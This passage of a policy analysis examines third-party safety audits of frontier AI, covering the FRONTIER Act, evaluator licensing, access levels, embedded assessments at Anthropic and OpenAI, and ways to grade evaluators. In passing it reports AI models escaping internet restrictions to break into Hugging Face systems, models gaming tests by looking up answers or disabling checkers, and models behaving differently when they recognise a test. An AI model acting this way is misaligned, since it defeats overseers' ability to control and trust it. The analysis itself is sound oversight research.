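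Industry's main argument for overriding state AI laws is consistency. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, warned that conflicting state rules hit smaller businesses hardest. The group has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), that figure rests on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging three frontier AI laws whose fullest duties fall on a handful of very rich companies.

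### From the June draft to the November rewrite

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft also covered fraud, education and the workforce. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), so the sponsors split it up. The frontier safety provisions went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

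The June draft would have required licensed auditors to check compliance every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill instead requires a licence for the adequacy assessment and leaves compliance checks to unlicensed auditors. It also replaces the revenue threshold with the tiers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the June draft would have established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, in law. Under the July bill, the new under secretary is the regulator.

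The override drew most of the opposition. In June it covered state laws on how companies build models, including laws that didn't deal with catastrophic risk. Saxena reports that it would have covered a California law on disclosing training data. More than 200 state legislators from both parties asked Congress to remove it, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). After the sponsors narrowed it, the advocacy group Public Knowledge switched from opposing the draft to supporting the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases, quotes similar praise from Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, though Purser still wanted improvements.

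The sponsors made one change in the other direction by removing the override's expiry date. The June version would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Keith quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, as objecting that "Three years is a lifetime in AI", an objection that applies even more strongly to the July text.

| | June draft | July bill | November plans |
|---|---|---|---|
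| Companies with outside checks | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Two tiers, by revenue and AI spending over 36 months | No announced change |
| Compliance | Licensed auditor, every six months | Unlicensed auditor, every year | New audit duties for AI that helps build its successors |
| Adequacy | Not a stated part of the six-monthly check | Licensed IVO, for the top tier | No announced change |
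| State laws overridden | Those on how companies build models | Those on frontier transparency, audits and incidents | Only those weaker than the federal law |
| Expiry | Three years | None | None announced |

Under Trahan's summary of 19 November, the federal law would become a floor and would no longer override state laws that are more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. That could be difficult to decide for Illinois, whose audit covers more subjects than the federal one but gives the auditor weaker access. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, a developer might have to undergo parts of both audits.

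### Rival designs

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already support third-party auditing. They agree less about the details. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act only in part and has made its own proposals. Anthropic released a framework in June 2026, and in October Politico published a bill the company had been circulating, which would not require evaluators to have a licence. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has proposed government review. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also wants the government to examine developers, with private verifiers only assisting.

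#### Should evaluators need a licence?

Licensing lets a regulator inspect an evaluator's methods before anyone relies on them, and it gives the evaluator a license it could lose. Without it, a developer can hire the least demanding evaluator. The public might not learn for years that the developer's safeguards are weak, because most weak safeguards are never tested by a serious attacker.

Opponents can object that Commerce would have to write regulations and judge applications before the first assessment, which would cause delay, and that testing methods may change faster than officials can approve them. Because there are few specialists, a strict regulator might license only one or two IVOs. An official could also refuse a licence for political reasons.

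The FRONTIER Act deals with some of this. It would let small specialist groups work as subcontractors to a licensed IVO, and compliance audits could begin before any licences are issued. It does less to limit political control, since the commerce secretary appoints the under secretary and the expert panels on licensing only advise. A licence seems easier to justify for adequacy assessments, which depend on judgement that outsiders can't easily check, than for comparing test logs with a framework.

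#### Public or private examiners?

A government examiner doesn't depend on developers for business and can use classified intelligence about weapons. CAISI already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and some members of Congress want more government testing. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has introduced a bill to create a framework for testing models before deployment (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

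The usual reply is that government can't hire quickly enough or pay enough. Money alone might not solve this. The June draft offered CAISI $300 million over three years, but new staff would have to come largely from the small pool of specialists that private evaluators also hire from. A single agency might also make the same mistake about every company, while several private bodies can try different methods.

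Government examiners can have conflicts of interest too. An administration might want a favoured company to release its model quickly, or a disliked one to wait. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House Democrats began investigating that month whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family had influenced his decisions on chip exports. The investigation has not established that they did. But the risk of such conflicts is a poor argument for the FRONTIER Act's private IVOs, because the same Commerce Department would license them.

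Some arrangements fall in between. Under the Americans for Responsible Innovation model, the government could hire private experts but draw the conclusion itself, though it would still need enough skilled staff to notice bad work. According to a Bloomberg report that Lau and colleagues cite, the White House has considered a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision.

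#### Compliance or adequacy?

A compliance audit mostly checks facts, such as whether a company ran a test before the release date, so two auditors should usually agree. An adequacy assessment depends on forecasts of disasters that have never happened, and the Center for Democracy and Technology finds little agreement on what the key risks are or how they might arise. A confident verdict from a licensed body could therefore reassure people more than the evidence justifies.

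But if nobody judges adequacy, developers gain by promising less. A supporter of compliance audits alone could answer that minimum requirements for frameworks would prevent this without asking a private body to weigh benefits against deaths. Such requirements would probably work against the worst frameworks, but a fixed minimum goes out of date and can't account for one model's unusual abilities or one company's weak safeguards.

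The FRONTIER Act uses both methods, but only in its top tier. A company that had spent $9 billion on AI would get only a compliance audit, even if its model were as dangerous as a top-tier competitor's. Neither examination has to take place before a particular model is released, so a developer could launch a new model between reports.

### The new Congress

Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined bill might reach the House floor in December. Democrats then won both chambers, according to Lau and colleagues by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

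Trahan no longer needs Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her bill will also compete with other Democratic plans. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own AI framework. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release and enforceable federal standards, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

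Getting a bill signed will be harder. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republican votes. President Trump's administration has opposed binding safety mandates, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in several areas but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

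These numbers make the override awkward for Trahan. A floor appeals to Democrats and many state legislators, but a single national rule was the bill's main appeal to industry and to Republicans who dislike regulation. The National Law Review now describes a congressional override of state AI laws as far less likely. If Congress passes nothing in 2027, the Illinois audit duty will begin on schedule in January 2028.

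## What makes a safety evaluation good, and can its quality be checked?

The Illinois law requires audits but doesn't define a good one. The EU code of practice requires model evaluations to be internally valid (right about the conditions tested), externally valid (right about other conditions) and reproducible. But an evaluator can claim all of this in a report, so a regulator who wants to check has to look at what goes into the evaluation.

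### The parts of quality

Seven things matter most in a safety evaluation: coverage of the relevant risks, effort to bring out the model's abilities, access, time, statistical care, independence, and whether the result holds outside the test. Strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, three days may be too short for a team to make use of complete access, and even a team with three months may test for the wrong danger.

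Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI itself, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. In their own testing, developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are easy to score because they are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI's review of the reports that developers publish with new models, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It also found that benchmarks were the only tests whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, because developers published too little about the others. So outsiders know most about question-and-answer tests, which are fairly remote from the danger.

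A model's score also depends on how hard the evaluator tries. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* calls this effort capability elicitation. The evaluator rewords the instructions, lets the model reason for longer and changes other settings until the score reflects what the model can do. An evaluator who tries too little will underestimate the model, but one who tries 50 sets of instructions and reports the best score will overestimate it, because the best score will be partly due to luck.

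The network therefore advises evaluators to split their questions into three sets: a few for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the total for tuning their methods, and the other 20–30% to keep unseen until the final run. It describes tuning on the final questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in evaluation.

Holding questions back from tuning leaves fewer for the final test, which makes the score less certain. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If those questions are a random sample of the ones that matter, the 95% confidence interval for its true score runs from about 71% to 87%. If the evaluator uses 75 questions for tuning and the model then gets 20 of the other 25 right, the score is still 80%, but the interval widens to about 61–91%. A company that had promised stronger safeguards above 85% couldn't tell from either result whether the model had passed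 that threshold. The network asks evaluators to report this kind of uncertainty, run each question several times, and have people check a sample of any answers graded by another AI model.

Evaluators have often had very little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more than 20 business days, an evaluator can design tests for the specific model, find bugs in those tests and run them again. But longer evaluations take more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release.

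An evaluator with no financial ties to the company can still lack independence if it isn't free to choose its methods or publish its results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of validating those the company has picked.

A regulator can learn about access, time and financial ties from the contract, but it's much harder to judge the evaluator's effort, or whether its tests resemble real use, without examining the work itself. The network's guidance helps with part of this, but it covers only automated tests that someone else has already built. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents on long tasks, studies of how much a model helps real people, measures of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. An evaluator could therefore follow all of the guidance without finding out whether a model's biology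 safeguards work.

### What access allows an evaluator to conclude

The EU code requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators, and says this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. It doesn't say what access an evaluator should get in each case. In their paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that they believe match the three phrases, with "best practice" as the lowest.

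| Access level | What the evaluator gets | What it can conclude | What it can't conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | The model's answers, sometimes its written reasoning, and minimal technical information | That a dangerous ability or a way past the safeguards exists | That a danger it didn't find is absent, or that the company's account of its own tests is true |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Some of the model's internal signals and substantial information about training, safeguards and internal tests | Roughly how capable the model is, and where the company's tests have gaps | Whether further training would bring out a hidden ability |
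| AL3, "more innovative" | Full access to the model's internals, the ability to train it further, and comprehensive information | How capable the model could become in skilled hands, with the most accuracy now possible | That no danger exists, or that the company runs its safeguards properly every day |

Internal signals can help testers detect rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of giving a dangerous answer each time someone asks a certain question. A tester who sees only the answers and asks 20 times has a 54% chance of never getting the dangerous one. A tester who also sees the probability of each possible next word could estimate the 3% almost directly, at least for short answers.

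Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for very large jumps or when the decision to release depends on the result. Developers worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal or misuse the model. To address this, Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators run some analyses through a controlled interface, without handing over the model's parameters, and borrowing precautions from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms. Some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or awkward for routine use.

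An auditor of a whole company needs more than access to the model. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve and how far those conclusions depend on trusting what the company says. At AAL-1, which they consider the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. For example, they might conclude that model A resisted the attacks they tried, but not that the company manages risk well across all its models or that it showed them everything relevant.

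At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the organisation. For instance, they could find that a model passed its tests but that staff routinely give it more permissions than the tests assumed. They still couldn't rule out a determined effort to deceive them. AAL-3 would require even fewer assumptions, and only AAL-4 would let auditors rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

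An Illinois compliance audit is hard to place on this scale. It looks at the whole company, as an AAL-2 audit does, but an auditor who reads only the records the developer supplies could depend on the company's word as much as an AAL-1 auditor does.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have begun to allow embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get access to systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's, usually at the developer's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, date the first one to March 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

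At about the same time, METR ran a broader pilot on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report states that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Without that statement, readers couldn't tell whether a redaction hid a trade secret or the main finding.

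In July 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators had two days on site at first and six in the end. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

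The incident strengthened the case for embedding evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research does this work itself, but its point about timing seems right. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-like access.

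#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give METR this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to these as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

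Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a company risk report and needs approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators would get more information and could publish without approval. These tiers make some sense as a way to build trust with new partners, but they mean an evaluator must satisfy the company to earn the right to criticise it freely.

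The publication terms were hard to agree on. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That might protect secrets, but it would make evaluators even scarcer and comparisons between companies harder.

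#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of models). Each has a separate task.

| Evaluator | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | A team of six spends four months on whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone could detect it | Two reports, with limits on what staff tell the team |
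| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour | Evaluators can disclose whether OpenAI made major redactions |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyses models during training to find and fix problems | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

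Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. The blogger thezvi quotes the detailed terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, but the public would not know whether the withheld information was trivial.

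Critics think the programme falls well short of the September promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that the assessors have narrow scopes and no access to OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

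The blog's most important criticism is that no OpenAI assessor has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An Illinois auditor will have that job, but probably with much less technical access. The two kinds of examination could therefore complement each other, but neither is a substitute for the other.

In the paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators editorial control and the same continuous access as internal risk staff, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also want serious unresolved problems to go to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body. METR's position at Anthropic comes much closer to this than any of OpenAI's pilots. Both companies have signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to use independent evaluators, but they are still acting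 voluntarily.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

A tester can show that a model is able to produce a working attack by getting it to produce one. If every attempt fails, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have prompted it badly, stopped too soon or tried the wrong kind of attack. Repeated failures make it more likely that the model lacks the ability, but confidence in that explanation grows slowly.

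Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard, and all fail. If each attempt had a probability *p* of working, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. If a million similar attempts followed the product's release, a 1% success rate would mean 10,000 successes. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts, all of them failures. These calculations also assume that real attackers resemble the testers, but real attackers can share tricks and choose the weakest point.

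A failed test isn't conclusive either. A high score on a test for dangerous abilities can overstate what a model can do, because models sometimes find shortcuts, such as looking up the answers online or disabling the part of a program that checks their work. An evaluator can usually tell whether this happened by reading the record of what the model did, but there is no such record for an attack that nobody thought to try.

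A pass also goes out of date as the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. For example, a report might hold only while the model has no internet access, though somebody would still have to notice if it gained access.

Recent models also often recognise that they are in a test, and may behave differently as a result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is an open research problem. As models improve, they get better at spotting made-up data and artificial situations, so newer models may recognise a test that seemed realistic to older ones.

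Reasoning about the test doesn't always make models look safer than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that reasoned a lot about the test obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. If these findings hold more widely, tests are better at ranking models than at predicting how often a given model will misbehave. A regulator usually needs the prediction, because even the best-ranked model may be unsafe.

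### How a regulator could grade evaluators

Because a pass is weak evidence, its value depends heavily on who gave it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a serious fault, and that evaluators never raise a false alarm. An evaluator who finds 90% of the faulty models will pass 80 sound models and two faulty ones, so about 2% of the models that pass are faulty. An evaluator who finds only 60% will pass eight faulty models along with the 80 sound ones, or about 9%. A model certified by the second evaluator is therefore nearly four times as likely to be faulty, even though the two certificates look identical. These rates are invented, and a regulator would have to find a way to measure the real ones.

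#### Planted faults

The regulator can check an evaluator's work most directly by planting faults and counting how many the evaluator finds. It might alter the dates in a set of test logs, switch off a safeguard in a private copy of a model, or use a model that researchers have given a hidden but harmless weakness. The evaluator would know that such checks happen, but not when.

If an evaluator has the same chance *p* of finding each of *n* faults, independently of the others, the chance of finding exactly *k* is C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* faults from *n*. The chance of passing is the sum of these chances for every *k* at or above the pass mark. Comparing the chance of passing at *p* = 90% and *p* = 60% shows how well the exercise separates a strong evaluator from a weaker one.

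| Planted faults | Pass mark | Chance that the 60% detector passes | Chance that the 90% detector fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 34% | 8% |
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 7% |
| 20 | 16 | 5% | 4% |

Five faults are too few, since a third of the weak evaluators would pass. Twenty are enough to keep the chances of passing a weak evaluator and of failing a good one to about 5% each. A regulator could spread them over several evaluations, but would wait longer for a result. Distinguishing an evaluator that detects 90% of faults from one that detects 80%, with the same error rates, would take about 140 faults. So a regulator can identify bad evaluators with a reasonable number of faults, but can't rank the good ones precisely.

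The calculation assumes that the faults are independent. If all 20 involve altered dates, the result will depend on whether the evaluator checks dates and won't be much evidence of its skill with safeguards. The regulator also has to include some clean cases, because an evaluator who reports a fault everywhere will catch every planted one. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, which is fairly easy for paperwork but hard for a dangerous ability that nobody has seen before.

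Testing evaluators in secret is difficult in practice. The regulator would need a real company's help to plant a fault there, and the company might warn an evaluator it likes. A fictitious developer with invented records and a small model would avoid this problem, but an experienced evaluator might recognise the exercise and work harder than usual, just as AI models can behave better when they know they are being tested.

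#### Repeat evaluations

A regulator could instead pay a second team to repeat a random sample of evaluations and compare the results. Researchers used such back-checks in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Back-checking an AI evaluation would require the same version of the model, so the developer would have to keep a copy available after newer versions replaced it. The power to order a second assessment under the FRONTIER Act would be more useful if developers were required to keep these copies.

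Two honest teams testing the same model will get different scores by chance. If the model scores 80 out of 100 with one team and 72 with the other, which uses a different 100 questions, the gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error. That is weak evidence that either team did anything wrong. Using the same questions would reduce the noise but hide any fault in the questions, and two teams that share a blind spot can agree and both be wrong. Repeat evaluations are best at catching fabricated results and careless work.

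#### Later incidents

Regulators could also judge evaluators by what happens to the models they pass. This measures real harm, but serious incidents are too rare to reliably distinguish careful evaluators from careless ones. Suppose two evaluators each have ten approved models in use, and each model has a 1% chance of a serious incident per year if the careful evaluator passed it and a 3% chance if the careless one did. After five years, the careless evaluator would have a 22% chance of a record with no incidents, while the careful one would have a 39% chance of at least one.

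Minor incidents and near misses are more common and would allow evaluators to be compared sooner. But an evaluator that takes on riskier clients will see more of them, as will one whose clients report honestly. A fair comparison would also have to exclude incidents outside the evaluator's task. For example, a team that tested only a finished model should not be blamed for a break-in during the training of a different one.

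#### Scored predictions

Evaluators could state their judgements as forecasts that can be checked later. Before a release, an evaluator might give a 70% chance that outside researchers will get past a certain safeguard within 90 days. The regulator would record the forecast and later calculate its Brier score, for which lower is better. The score is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

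This formula rewards honesty. If an evaluator believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*, its expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. An evaluator that believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.27 if it reports 95% to sound more certain, and 0.57 if it reports 10% to please the client.

Forecasts would have to stay sealed until the deadline, because attackers could use them to find weaknesses. A developer might also fix a safeguard after a good warning and so prevent the predicted event, so the regulator would score only forecasts whose conditions still held. Evaluators can show skill only on questions that resolve fairly often. A good record of forecasting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards, is some evidence of good judgement about catastrophic attacks, but the two may require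 different knowledge.

#### Who would do the grading

Planted faults seem the best starting point for compliance audits, where the regulator knows the right answer in advance. Adequacy assessments often have no known right answer, so the regulator would have to rely more on forecasts and repeat assessments. Weighting tradable certificates by quality would also depend on grades like these, and would give evaluators a financial reason to game them.

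Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US-listed companies. The nonprofit could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. It would need people who can design a convincing planted fault or repeat a difficult safeguard test, so it would have to compete for staff with the evaluators it was grading.

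## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

An evaluator that reports bad news risks losing future work. The developer may hire a different evaluator next year, and other developers may hear which evaluators are strict. A ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one in Illinois, doesn't remove this incentive, because it protects only the current fee and the developer can still give the next contract to any evaluator it likes.

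Suppose an evaluator would make $5 million in profit over the next few years if it kept a developer's work, and a critical report would cut its chance of keeping that work from 90% to 50%. Writing the critical report would then cost it $2 million in expected profit. If a lenient report has only a 2% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to outweigh that loss. If someone checked a fifth of all reports and caught every lenient one among them, any penalty above $10 million would be enough.

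Real evaluators are rarely that mercenary, and many joined the field because they fear a catastrophe. But they can be lenient without lying, for example by ending testing a day early or by calling a weakness moderate when they could fairly have called it serious.

### Why manufacturers can pay for product tests

Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that this conflict is the main design flaw in proposals for IVOs. Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies that lost their reputation in the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities shopped around for a favourable rating.

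Supporters of private verification prefer to cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil responds that UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, with backing from fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Weil thinks testing paid for by manufacturers still works because the person who buys a product is usually the person it would hurt. Someone choosing a kettle doesn't want a fire in the kitchen, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to want a rigorous test.

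Frontier AI mostly endangers people other than the customer, so customers have little reason to pay extra for a model that a strict evaluator has examined. Businesses do care about everyday faults, such as an AI agent deleting their files, and a safety mark like UL's might work for those. Unlike appliance failures, which are common enough to damage a careless laboratory's reputation, AI catastrophes are too rare to do the same to an evaluator.

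Defenders of IVOs reply that the government can revoke a lenient IVO's licence. Weil objects that this would require a public body that can second-guess technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful companies, and that a government with such a body would have much less reason to outsource evaluations. This objection is slightly overstated, because checking a sample of evaluations takes fewer experts than carrying out all of them.

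### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that these incentives matter comes from factories in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

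The system already had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, nobody could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Yet plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. Taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost up to about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

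#### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have these audits, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
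- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers divided the gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant by that pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how much readings normally vary. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two figures. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly would score zero.

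#### What happened to the reports

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results were clearest for soot and dust from boilers. Auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously concentrated between 75% and 100% of the limit.

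| Rules | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. The new rules cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%, but the 39% in the table suggests that some false reporting continued.

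The new rules seem to have changed how auditors reported, rather than just attracting better auditors. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. This is encouraging for anyone designing a mandate, because the firms became much more truthful when their incentives changed, even though some psychologists cited by Duflo and colleagues doubt that auditors can stay impartial when they are deeply involved with a client.

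#### What happened to the pollution

In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

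The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the improvement. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants that submitted audits. Honest reports would probably have reduced river pollution less if the regulator had seldom acted on them. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, and the new rules didn't significantly change that share.

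#### Which part worked?

The experiment can't answer this, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. With only 473 plants, testing each part separately wouldn't have produced useful estimates.

When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the researchers introduced it at all the plants under the new rules at the same time, so something else that changed that January could be responsible. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors under the old rules became more accurate after a surprise back-check.

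Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. An auditor on a generous flat fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked its work, and an auditor subject only to back-checks would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. So the trial is good evidence for the whole package but doesn't show that changing who pays would help on its own. It also didn't test a pool financed by industry, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

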